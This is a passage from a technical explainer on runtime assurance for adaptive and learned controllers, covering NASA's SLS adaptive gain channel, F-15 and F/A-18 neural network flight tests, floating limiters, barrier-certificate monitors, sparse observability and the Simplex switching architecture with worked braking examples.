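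These choices follow a principle that VanZwieten and colleagues call "do no harm". The adaptive part should improve the rocket's chances in abnormal conditions without adding unacceptable risk to a normal flight, and should return to the baseline when adaptation is no longer needed. The designers also required that engineers be able to turn it off or remove it from the software. In the 2012 simulations, it was off for the first 10 seconds after liftoff, while the rocket cleared the tower. The damper's filters were already running during that time so that they would settle before the software enabled the gain.

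### Tests and flights

Orr and VanZwieten used the same settings in all ten simulated cases, so they did not tune the channel to any one failure. In three cases the gain barely changed, and in three it improved the flight slightly. In the other four, the rocket was lost with the baseline alone but survived with the adaptive gain.

One of the four tests combined a strong wind shear with an aerodynamic moment three times larger than the baseline's designers had assumed. The gain rose to about 1.5 near the peak of air pressure on the rocket, and the rocket stayed under control. Another test lowered the rocket's bending frequency by 30 percent and doubled the bending signal at the sensor. As soon as the software turned on the adaptive part, the gain dropped almost to 0.5, which stopped the baseline from shaking the rocket apart. This was a severe test, since errors in the bending frequency are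 often only 5 to 10 percent, but the channel's own designers chose it.

VanZwieten and colleagues count 95 launch-like trajectories in the 2013 F/A-18 flights. The total of more than 100 probably includes runs for other purposes. A few of the flights tested whether the channel could stop a real structure from shaking. For these tests, described in *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues first shook the fuselage with the tail surfaces and measured its bending at about 9.5 cycles a second. The control loop's response at that frequency is normally far too weak to sustain an oscillation, so they added a filter that amplified it until the loop became unstable.

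The test's designers chose an amount of instability that the channel could correct within its limits. The predicted excess was 3.3 dB, or a factor of 1.46, so the channel had to lower the gain below about 0.68 to stop the oscillation. It could lower the gain as far as 0.5, and in flight it did suppress the oscillation. An excess of 8 dB would have needed a gain of about 0.4, which is below the lower limit. The test therefore confirmed that the damper works on a real airframe for a fault already known to be correctable within the channel's limits.

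The 2017 assessment measured the benefit for the rocket itself in a detailed simulation. The engineers changed the baseline's gain until the rocket became unstable, once with the adaptive part on and once with it off. The adaptive part added 5 dB of gain margin on average, out of a possible 6 dB or so, which let the rocket tolerate a gain error about 1.8 times larger. It also reduced the phase margin, a measure of how much extra delay the loop can tolerate, by about 5 degrees. The guideline for phase margin is 30 degrees.

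The mathematical proof covers less than the simulations do. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall proved stability with a modified error term and modified leakage, and recommended changing the software to match. The proof omits the spectral damper, because they had no suitable method for it, and doesn't explicitly account for the hard limits. Engineers examined the damper with approximate methods and tested the whole system on 48 difficult simulated cases.

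Artemis I launched without a crew on 16 November 2022. The adaptive part was active until the main engines cut off, and the gain generally stayed within 10 percent of 1. It moved further from 1 in yaw, the rocket's left and right motion, between 110 and 130 seconds after liftoff, when the two solid boosters were burning out. The thrust of the two boosters never falls at exactly the same rate, so engineers had expected the gain to respond. It stayed well within the range they had predicted.

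In roll, the gain changed more than the simulations had suggested. Later analysis pointed to friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel. NASA's control engineers had long regarded that friction as negligible, according to *Gimbal Bearing Friction in the SLS Core Stage Thrust Vector Control System*. The small change in gain therefore revealed an error in the model, even though the baseline controller had coped with it.

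The rocket first carried astronauts, a crew of four, on Artemis II, launched on 1 April 2026. NASA (2026) reported in its first assessment that the rocket had placed the capsule accurately in orbit. The assessment includes no data on the adaptive gain, so the published measurements still come from Artemis I.

### Clipped corrections on a simulated robot

In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) applied several of these limits to an added correction instead of a gain. They froze neural networks that had learned to control simulated robots, then added a channel loosely modelled on the cerebellum, a part of the brain that corrects movements. The channel learned while the robot ran, from the difference between the robot's joint positions and those recorded during normal running.

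The program clips the correction at each joint to 0.15. For comparison, commands to one of the robots, a two-legged runner, range from -1 to 1. The program also ignores tracking errors below 0.25 and projects the weights onto a bounded set, although the paper's list of settings doesn't give the size of that set. A multiplier called the channel's authority grows while the robot's average reward is well below its best and otherwise decays toward zero, which applies leakage to the whole channel.

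The program also suppresses corrections that oppose the baseline. It multiplies the correction at each joint by the baseline's command there and adds up the results. If the total is negative, it drops the whole correction. For example, if the baseline commands 0.5 and 0.2 at two joints and the channel outputs corrections of -0.1 and 0.1, the total is -0.03, so the program drops both.

The gate stops the channel from working against the baseline, but it also stops the channel from reducing the baseline's command when that would help. On the rocket, a gain of 0.5 is equivalent to adding a correction of minus half the baseline's command. The gate would block that correction, even though it saved the simulated rocket whose structure was shaking.

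Jayasinghe and colleagues tested the robots with weakened motors, stiffer joints and more friction underfoot. With moderate faults, the channel raised the runner's combined score across the three faults by 66 percent over the frozen network alone. A four-legged robot gained about 23 percent. The humanoid robot gained 67 percent, calculated from its scores, though the paper's abstract gives 53 percent. Results varied a lot between runs. When its motors were weakened, the humanoid averaged 13,981 points with the channel and 8,168 without it, but the standard deviations were around 5,000.

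With some of the most severe faults, the four-legged robot and the humanoid did worse with the channel than without it. The paper attributes this to failures of balance and coordination that corrections at individual joints cannot fix. It offers no formal guarantee of stability, although it reports no instability in any of its experiments, all of which were in simulation. Capping the size of the corrections would not be enough to guarantee stability, because even a small push at the wrong moment can topple a walking robot.

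### Too weak to do harm or good

A limit tight enough to make a channel harmless can also make it useless, because right adjustments need as much range as wrong ones. A range of 6 dB lets the rocket's channel correct errors of up to a factor of two in the baseline's gain, but it also lets a faulty channel use up all of a 6 dB margin.

Orr and VanZwieten write that keeping the limits inside the baseline's margins would restrict what the channel could achieve but make the first flights easier to certify. They also allow an upper limit slightly beyond the gain at which a normal rocket becomes unstable. This would help if the real rocket responded much more weakly to steering than its model. But a normal rocket would be lost if the gain stuck at that limit, so a designer who chooses it has to rely on the rest of the control law, or on a monitor, to prevent this.

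Some of the evidence suggests that the rocket's channel does very little. It made almost no difference in the standard simulations, which vary about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings. When engineers doubled most of the variations, it still made little difference, except in yaw as the boosters burned out. On Artemis I, the baseline would probably have been enough without it. During some parts of the flight, engineers deliberately shake the rocket to measure its response, and they make the channel less sensitive so that it doesn't react to the shaking. This can reduce the margin it adds from 5 dB to as little as 2.8 dB.

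But the designers were aiming for these results. Large changes in ordinary conditions would suggest a badly tuned baseline, and the fair test of the channel is a fault that the baseline can't handle. The four simulated rescues and the F/A-18 test all involved such faults, and in each a change of less than a factor of two was enough.

VanZwieten and colleagues list three rocket losses from the 1990s that a similar controller might have prevented, all due to errors in the designers' models. One was a Conestoga rocket lost in 1995. Its designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending modes and had not run a full vibration test. The control system interacted with the bending, and the steering swung back and forth until it ran out of hydraulic fluid.

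A limit of a factor of two seems wide enough to help with moderate errors in a model, which are a fairly common reason for losing a new rocket. Neither this limit nor a wider one would help if an engine failed to swivel at all.

A limit is harder to set for robots that must cope with unknown damage, because nobody can say in advance how much correction they will need. For lasting faults, Jayasinghe and colleagues wait until the channel has learned a steady correction, then train a separate fixed component to supply it. The channel returns to small adjustments with its full range available. This preserves the tight limit but changes the baseline, and the new baseline needs testing before it can serve as a safe fallback.

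Their other solution is to keep the channel's authority low in normal use and let it grow only when performance is poor. However, the rule raises authority whenever the reward stays low, whether the fault or the correction is the cause, so if the correction is making the robot stumble, the rule will strengthen it.

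## Monitors that switch the channel off

A limiter treats helpful and harmful corrections of the same size alike. To switch the channel off only when it is doing harm, a monitor needs evidence that distinguishes the two, and each kind of evidence misses some faults.

| What the monitor watches | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The system's state, such as its speed or acceleration | Trouble from any cause, once it affects the machine | Trouble that is already too far advanced when the readings change |
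| The channel's output | Sudden or extreme commands, before the machine responds | Wrong commands of ordinary size and speed |
| Agreement between redundant sources | A fault in one source | A fault that all the sources share |
| How unfamiliar the input is | Conditions unlike the training data | Mistakes on familiar inputs |
| A heartbeat, meaning a regular signal that the channel is running | A crash or a broken connection | A channel that sends wrong commands on time |

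A design can combine several of these. The redesigned MCAS, for example, compares two sensors and also limits its own commands.

### Watching the state

The simplest state monitor compares each reading separately with a fixed limit, so it cannot detect that a machine is moving steadily toward that limit. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects such a trend. It relies on a barrier certificate, a function that gives every state of the machine a score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold and the machine starts at a score of 0.02, the chance that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 2 percent.

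When the score comes from a function learned from data, it may be wrong in conditions that the data did not cover. The monitor therefore tests it by placing a running bet that the score will rise. It starts with a stake of 1, and at each step it multiplies the stake by

$$1 + \lambda\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the score and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before it sees the change. If the certificate is valid, the stake should not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. So the monitor can trip at 20.

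The stake in a bet like this takes time to grow. Suppose the score rises by 0.05 at every step. With $\lambda = 2$, the stake grows by 10 percent a step and reaches 20 after 32 steps, by which time the score has risen by 1.6 and the machine may already be unsafe. With $\lambda = 5$, the stake reaches 20 in only 14 steps, but it also shrinks by a quarter whenever the score falls by 0.05. Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements. Together with a preset intervention, the monitor reduced the number of unsafe runs, and each check took 0.43 milliseconds on average.

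A state monitor's usefulness also depends on which outcomes its designers treat as failures. A car with a faulty route planner can drive safely and still miss all its destinations. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a monitor that predicts how the whole mission will develop and rejects commands that would spoil it. In simulation, cars with this monitor completed more missions than cars whose monitors checked only for driving risks.

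### Unfamiliar inputs and missing signals

Novelty monitors compare the channel's input with its training data, but a neural network can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. In experiments on standard datasets, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety (*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*). One reason is that a network usually makes mistakes on some of its training data, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out, and a novelty monitor would pass those inputs as familiar. According to *Monitizer* (2024), success with one kind of unfamiliar input also does not carry over to another.

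Switching the channel off wrongly matters more when the channel is meant for emergencies. Damage to an aircraft produces readings nobody has seen before, so a strict novelty monitor would switch the channel off in the conditions it was built for. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that an uncertainty estimate can show when there is no longer enough evidence to keep relying on the learned component, though it does not guarantee safety.

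A heartbeat is much simpler. The channel sends a message at fixed intervals, and the monitor trips when one fails to arrive. Each message should contain a number that changes every time, because a broken connection can leave the last good value in memory, where the monitor could mistake it for a new one. People watching a display also need to know when its data is old. In the control room for NASA's F-15 tests, the displays flashed if they stopped receiving new data.

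### One network computer and four flight computers

NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. The test aircraft had four flight computers with no mechanical backup, and canards (small control surfaces ahead of the wings). Engineers simulated damage in flight by freezing one of the stabilators, the tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll, or by changing how the canards responded to make the aircraft less stable.

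A research controller calculated how to move the surfaces, and three neural networks added corrections in roll, pitch and yaw. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the law by which each network learned:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -G\,\bigl(Z B_a + L\,|Z|\,W\bigr), \qquad U_{ad} = W^{T} B_a$$

$B_a$ is the list of inputs, such as the pilot's commands and the aircraft's angle of attack. $W$ holds one weight for each input, and the correction $U_{ad}$ is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The learning signal $Z$ combines the present error in the aircraft's rotation with that error's rate of change and its total over time. $G$ sets the learning speed.

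The term with $L$ limits the weights. For a single input that never exceeds size $B$, the two terms balance when the weight reaches $B/L$, so the weight cannot grow past that value however long the error lasts. With $B = 1$ and $L = 0.5$, the maximum is 2. When the learning signal falls to zero, both terms vanish and the weight stays where it is, whereas the steady leakage on NASA's rocket would gradually erase what the network had learned.

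The networks ran in a single research computer, which engineers call a single-string arrangement. This made the hardware and software simpler, but left no second copy to compare with the first. The software was also easier to change than ordinary flight software. Bosworth lists it in his slides, *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, as Class B code generated automatically from the engineers' diagrams, while the control laws were Class A code running on all four flight computers.

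NASA added a processor to each of the redundant flight computers to run the research control laws, the limits and the safety monitors (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). If the monitors had shared a computer with the network, one fault could have produced a wrong command and disabled the monitors at the same time.

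The system was also off by default. Engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared and checked each selection. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the pilot's three ways to disengage the network.

### Too late at 6 g

The engineers' main concern was a hardover, in which the network suddenly commands a control surface to move a long way and holds it there. This could overload the structure and injure the pilot. The pilots required that switching the network off change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways from steady flight.

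The first monitor checked 16 measurements against fixed limits. For example, the angle of attack had to stay between -4 and 12 degrees, and the altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. If any measurement went outside its limits, the monitor switched off both the network and the research controller that the network had been adjusting, and the aircraft returned to a separate controller that used its conventional control laws.

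Engineers then simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor tripped at 6 g, but the acceleration kept rising to about 10.5 g. A tail surface has to rotate the aircraft before the wings produce the extra lift, so the nose was already swinging upward when the monitor tripped, and removing the command did not stop it at once. In a simulated roll hardover, Larson and colleagues judged the response unacceptable, but the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

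A lower limit would have tripped sooner, but the test flights included deliberate turns at 3 and 4 g. An accelerometer alone cannot distinguish the start of such a turn from the start of a hardover.

### The floating limiter

The replacement watched the network's command instead. It worked in five steps:

1. The limiter keeps a window around the command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
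2. The window moves to centre itself on the command, but only at a set drift rate. A slowly changing command carries the window along, while a fast one runs into its edge.
3. At the edge, the limiter passes on the value of the edge instead of the command. From then on the correction can change no faster than the window moves.
4. The limiter also tells the network to stop learning, so that no hidden correction builds up, and it starts a timer.
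5. If the command stays at the edge for 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, or 0.10 seconds in pitch, the aircraft reverts to its conventional control laws. If the command comes away from the edge sooner, the timer returns to zero.

There are also fixed outer limits, which trip the system immediately. Without them, a command that grew slowly enough could carry the window anywhere.

Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give a formula for the upper edge of the window, $b$, at step $n$:

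$$b_n = \min\bigl(s_n + w,\; b_{n-1} + r\,\Delta t\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the network's command, $w$ is the distance from the command to the edge, $r$ is the drift rate and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The lower edge follows the same rule in reverse.

The network's pitch command was an angular acceleration. Larson and colleagues list a $w$ of 52 degrees per second squared and, before any simulated damage, a drift rate of only 1 degree per second cubed. If the command jumps from 0 to 200 degrees per second squared and stays there, the limiter passes on 52 at first and 52.1 a tenth of a second later, when the timer runs out. By then, even an aircraft that responded instantly would be rotating at only about 5 degrees per second, compared with 20 without the limiter.

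Such a tight window would also block the large corrections a damaged aircraft needs, so the limiter loosened when the simulated damage began and changed its settings again three seconds later. With a frozen stabilator, the drift rate in pitch rose to 60, which let the network reach a correction of 200 in about two and a half seconds.

These settings depended on the type and size of the failure, which the pilot had selected in advance on a cockpit panel. The type and size of real damage are not known in advance, so a limiter in service would need either one compromise setting or a way to diagnose the damage.

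### What the limiter prevented, and what it interrupted

In the pitch-up simulation, the floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g. Larson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a hardover on a damaged aircraft in level flight, where the normal reading is 1 g:

| | Altered canards | Frozen stabilator |
|---|---|---|
| Peak vertical acceleration without the limiter | 11 g | 8.5 g |
| Peak vertical acceleration with the limiter | About 2.5 g | About 2.5 g |
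| Peak sideways acceleration without the limiter | 2.5 g | 1.75 g |
| Peak sideways acceleration with the limiter | Under 0.25 g | Under 0.25 g |
| Forward fuselage load without the limiter | Over 200% of the design limit | Over 150% of the design limit |
| Forward fuselage load with the limiter | Well under 80% | Well under 80% |

With the limiter, the vertical change was about 1.5 g, within the pilots' requirement of 2 g. To clear each test manoeuvre, engineers simulated it repeatedly and inserted the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They did not fly a condition if any run exceeded 80 percent of the design limit load. The exception was when the scripted stick movements had contributed to the excess load and runs with a pilot's recorded movements stayed within that threshold. All these hardovers were simulated, so the results depend on the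 models of the aircraft and its structure.

In a few simulations the limiter tripped too readily, disengaging the network almost as soon as the network came on, or partway through a manoeuvre, usually because the pitch command had hit the edge of its window. This happened with the most severe simulated damage, when the network had the most to correct. Recorded inputs from a human pilot solved the problem in the simulator, because the pilot compensated for some of the damage.

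The pilot also had to pull back the stick no faster than the window could drift, which Larson and colleagues considered a reasonable compromise. In flight tests, Bomben and colleagues found no false trips with normal flying, but aggressive flying disengaged the system a few times. That is a good record for a test programme, where the pilot can choose to fly smoothly, but a pilot with a damaged aircraft may have to manoeuvre hard and could disengage the network by doing so.

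### Does it always help to watch the cause?

The floating limiter succeeded because the network's command changes before the aircraft responds. The command is also a number inside a computer, so it has no sensor noise, and it comes only from the network. The first monitor relied on the combined effect of the network, the pilot and the air.

NASA had also considered monitoring the forces on the aircraft's structure. An existing model could estimate 45 loads at 20 places, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway. Engineers kept correcting its limits between flights, and each correction to an onboard version would have required changing and retesting the flight software. They used the model on the ground instead.

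However, watching the command only catches faults that make it look abnormal, and another fault in the F-15's networks did not. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, traces this fault to one of the networks' inputs, the research controller's own feedback correction. This input came from the same error as the learning signal $Z$ and usually had the same sign. The learning law multiplies the two, so their product was usually positive and the weight tended to grow in one direction, much like the gain driven by $x^2$ that could only grow.

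Signals between the network and the flight computers also arrived 0.05 to 0.06 seconds late. When the pilot moved the stick, the delay created an error that no correction could remove, and the weight grew. A large enough weight made the aircraft oscillate, which increased the error and made the weight grow faster. The ceiling of $B/L$ also rose, because this input grew with the error. NASA relied on fixed weight limits and large dead zones to contain the growth.

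A command that swings back and forth can stay inside the floating limiter's window, and even if it touches the edge, the timer resets when the command reverses. Pilots noticed the problem in formation flight with a frozen stabilator, where they and the network tended to drive the aircraft into oscillation. On a scale where lower is better, their average handling rating was 4 without the network and 5 with it, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7.

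The canard tests showed that the change could be gradual. The network made the less stable aircraft more stable, as intended, but its weights did not always settle. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a test in which the pilot twice moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The second time, one weight reached its limit and the control loop's gain rose further. Because the aircraft was following its commands better, its performance gave no warning that the gain was approaching a level that could shake the structure. The system had no onboard measure of its stability margin.

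To catch this kind of fault, a monitor would have to look for oscillation, as the spectral damper on NASA's rocket does, or estimate the stability margin. NASA instead removed the troublesome input from the network, slowed its learning during abrupt manoeuvres and let its weights decay. Pilots gave the new version an average rating of 3 with the same frozen stabilator.

Napolitano and colleagues also found reason not to rely on a single signal. In simulation, any of the 36 signals they considered, 18 from the network and 18 from errors in the aircraft's rotation, could be the first to reveal a problem. In one case the network's output revealed the fault but the sum of its weights did not, and in another the reverse happened. They still cut the list to six, because a simpler monitor is easier to test. They kept three network outputs and three rotation errors, so the monitor still covered both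 the cause of a problem and its effect on the aircraft.

The F-15's lesson is therefore strongest for sudden faults in fast machines, where the consequence appears too late to act on. It is weaker for slow faults, such as an insulin pump giving slightly too much every hour. The pump never issues an unusual command, but the error will show up in the patient's falling blood sugar, perhaps in time to correct it.

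### When the monitor is wrong

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways monitors themselves can fail, including stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts, and calls for designers to specify in advance how a monitor should behave when it fails. For a fail-closed channel, losing the monitor should trip the switch, so the switch needs a heartbeat from the monitor as well as one from the channel. The drawback is that each monitor failure also switches off a channel that may have been working well.

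A monitor that keeps running can be wrong for the same reason as the channel. Suppose a sensor reads 5 degrees too high. A network that uses the reading will correct an error that does not exist, and a state monitor that uses the same sensor will allow the correction. The floating limiter does not depend on sensors, but it would detect this fault only if the false reading produced an abrupt or very large command.

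Comparing four computers that run the same program exposes a broken computer but not a mistake in the program. The F-15's limiter also relied on settings that engineers had tuned in a simulator. That simulator had predicted a larger effect from the altered canards than the flights showed, so its errors could have carried over into the settings on all four computers.

Corrupted measurements are harder to deal with than noisy ones because their errors need not average out. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out how many corrupted measurements a monitor can tolerate in a mobile phone network where a learned controller balances the load between cells. Many of the measurements come from phones that the operator does not control.

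The answer depends on observability. A system is observable if its measurements over time are enough to work out its complete state. It is $k$-sparse observable if this remains true after the removal of any $k$ measurement channels. For a system with $m$ state variables that follows $x_{n+1} = Ax_n$ and produces measurements $y_n = Cx_n$, engineers can test this by stacking the matrices

$$C,\; CA,\; CA^2,\; \ldots,\; CA^{m-1}$$

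and deleting the rows that belong to the removed channels. The system passes if the remaining matrix has rank $m$ for every choice of $k$ channels.

Suppose up to $q$ channels may be corrupted, and the monitor should interrupt the learned controller only when the system has actually left its permitted region. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable. The proof assumes noiseless measurements, instant switching and a learned controller that can push the system in directions the monitor cannot detect.

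Thermometers in a tank illustrate the factor of two. If one of three is wrong, the other two still agree on the true temperature. With only two thermometers, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which. The condition for $q = 1$ requires that a reading remain after any two thermometers are removed, so three thermometers meet it and two do not.

A monitor sometimes needs only enough information about the state to tell whether the system is safe, which can make the condition easier to meet. In Al-Eryani's model of six cells, a monitor that needed the complete state could tolerate one corrupted channel. A monitor could tolerate two if safety depended on a single cell and three if it depended on the total load, but still only one if it depended on three alternating cells.

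With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety with certainty, because the monitor may reject the true state as inconsistent with its measurements. The guarantee then holds except with the probability of that mistake.

If the condition fails, a safe state and an unsafe one can fit the same measurements. The monitor can still protect the system by failing closed, which here means tripping whenever any state that fits the measurements is outside the permitted region. With noiseless measurements, it will never miss a dangerous state, but it will sometimes switch off a channel that is working properly. How well this protects the system depends on the fallback.

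The other remedy is to add measurements that outsiders cannot influence. If every reading from a phone might be corrupted, the readings made inside the operator's own equipment must be sufficient by themselves. In the six-cell model, three trusted counters were enough for the monitor to tolerate the corruption of all six phone-based channels. With only two counters, the monitor tolerated two corrupted channels when the counters were in adjacent cells but only one when they were far apart, although Al-Eryani warns that another network could give the opposite result.

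A monitor that reads only messages from the component it supervises has no trusted measurement, so it cannot tolerate even one corrupted source. The floating limiter also checks only the network's output, but it does not rely on the network's reports about its own condition. It bounds the same value that is sent to the flight controls, so the limits apply whether a wrong command is deliberate or accidental.

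## Switching off while the fallback can still recover

A monitor can detect a fault correctly and still trip too late, as the first monitor on NASA's F-15 did in the simulated pitch-up. Its limits did not account for how much room the fallback needed. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, leaves an untrusted controller in charge only while the fallback could still take over safely.

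### A simple controller behind a complex one

The original aim was to let factories upgrade their control software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains that many factories kept outdated programs because a faulty change could halt the plant. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output, but this made upgrades harder. The old version outvoted the new one until engineers had upgraded most of the computers, and after that the new version's output was used even when it was wrong. Copies can also share a design fault, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as common in learned components.

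Simplex instead uses two different controllers and a decision module. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify. The decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the baseline if one is too risky. With a learned adjustment channel, the advanced controller is the baseline plus the channel's correction, and the decision module is a monitor that can set $s$ to 0.

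Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced a pendulum upright. They invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. There may be no way to check whether a steering command is correct, but the decision module can predict where the command would leave the machine. If the baseline could still recover from there, the command is safe to try. In Sha's practical example, the Boeing 777, the complex main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions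 that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

### The recoverable region

A machine can be beyond recovery before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

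The recoverable region $R$ leaves out such states. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unsafe states,

$$R = \{x : \text{the fallback, starting from } x, \text{ keeps the system out of } \mathcal{U} \text{ forever}\}$$

The region from which recovery is possible depends on the fallback, so a car with better brakes has a larger one. It also depends on what counts as unsafe. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a conventional controller as the fallback for a delivery robot whose main controller had learned by trial and error. The fallback could steer the robot back to its path from some distance away, but the robot might leave the pavement on the way, so they limited the region to states within a metre of the path.

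A digital controller issues a command, holds it for a short period $\eta$, then issues another. Suppose the advanced controller proposes command $u$ in state $x$. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, require the decision module to switch if

$$\text{Reach}_{\le\eta}(x,u) \cap \mathcal{U} \neq \varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Reach}_{=\eta}(x,u) \not\subseteq R$$

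This is the forward switching condition. $\text{Reach}_{\le\eta}$ contains every state the system might pass through during the step, and $\text{Reach}_{=\eta}$ contains every state it might be in at the end. The first part of the condition rules out a collision during the step, and the second rules out ending the step in a state from which the fallback can no longer recover.

The proof of safety covers one command at a time. Suppose the system starts in $R$. If the condition is false, the command is harmless and the system is still in $R$ when the next command arrives. If the condition is true, the module rejects the command and the fallback takes over from a state in $R$. The proof holds for any advanced controller, however badly it behaves, so engineers can retrain a neural network controller without repeating it.

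### Braking before a wall

Suppose a car is travelling toward a wall at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its fallback is to brake at 6 m/s². Braking from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, which is 18.75 m here. If the brakes take half a second to act, the car covers another 7.5 m first. The latest safe switch therefore comes 26.25 m from the wall. At any speed, the car is recoverable if its distance from the wall, $d$, satisfies

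$$d \ge 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12}$$

The decision also depends on the learned controller's next command. Suppose it issues a command every 0.1 seconds and the car is 28 m from the wall. If the command is to hold speed, the car will be 26.5 m from the wall after the next step, which is still enough room to stop, so the monitor should allow it. If the command is to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will be in almost the same place but moving at 15.3 m/s, and it will need 27.2 m to stop, so the monitor should reject the command.

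Engineers rarely know the braking exactly, since it varies with the road, the tyres and the load. A cautious designer assumes weaker brakes, which moves the switch further from the wall. If the real brakes still manage 6 m/s², the car then stops well short:

| Braking the monitor assumes | Distance at which it switches | Gap left when the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 26.25 m | None |
| 5 m/s² | 30.0 m | 3.75 m |
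| 4 m/s² | 35.6 m | 9.4 m |
| 3 m/s² | 45.0 m | 18.75 m |

Suppose the learned controller normally starts braking 40 m from the wall, at about 3 m/s², and stops smoothly with 2 m to spare. With any of the first three estimates, it can finish the stop by itself. With the last estimate, the monitor takes over at 45 m, before the learned controller starts braking. This happens on every approach, so the learned controller never brakes and the passengers always get an emergency stop.

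Overestimating how hard the car can brake is worse than underestimating it. If the monitor's calculation uses a deceleration of 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, a car that switches to the fallback 26.25 m from the wall hits it at 8.7 m/s.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller was the pilot, and the system did not have to identify what had gone wrong with him to recover the aircraft.

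### Four ways to find the boundary

The car's region can be calculated with one line of algebra, but most machines have more variables and no such formula. For those machines, engineers have four main ways to calculate when to switch.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A set fixed in advance | Recovery from every state in the set, if the set lies inside the true region | Very little computing, but early trips where the set is too small |
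| A barrier formula | Safety at every future step, if the barrier and its error bound are valid | Little computing, but a valid barrier can be hard to find |
| Reachability at run time | Safety in the present situation, including the uncertainties in the model | Heavy computing that may not finish in time |
| Simulating the fallback | Safety along the simulated path | Computing that grows with the length of the simulation |

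**Fixed sets.** Engineers often use an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that fits inside the recoverable region. For a balancing machine it might be

$$\left(\frac{\text{tilt}}{10^\circ}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{tilt rate}}{50^\circ/\text{s}}\right)^2 < 1$$

A tilt of 8 degrees is inside the ellipsoid if the machine is still, but outside it if the tilt is changing at 40 degrees a second, because (8/10)² + (40/50)² is 1.28, which is more than 1. Separate limits of 10 degrees and 50 degrees a second would have allowed both states. Designers can shrink the ellipsoid by the furthest the state could move before the next step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes.

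**Barrier formulas.** Damare and colleagues use a function $h$ that is negative in unsafe states and cannot fall below zero from a positive value while the fallback is in control. (The barrier certificate in Cao and colleagues' monitor has the opposite sign, with high scores for danger.) The monitor uses the rates of change of $h$ to predict its value one step ahead, $\hat h$, and subtracts the largest possible error in the prediction, $\lambda$. It switches if

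$$\hat h - \lambda \le 0$$

or if the state might leave the range in which the error bound holds.

The car's spare distance, $d - 0.5v - v^2/12$, shows how the prediction works. When $d$ is 28 m, the spare distance is 1.75 m. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s², the spare distance shrinks at 24 m/s, so the predicted value 0.1 seconds later is -0.65 m. The exact value is -0.67 m, and $\lambda$ has to cover the difference.

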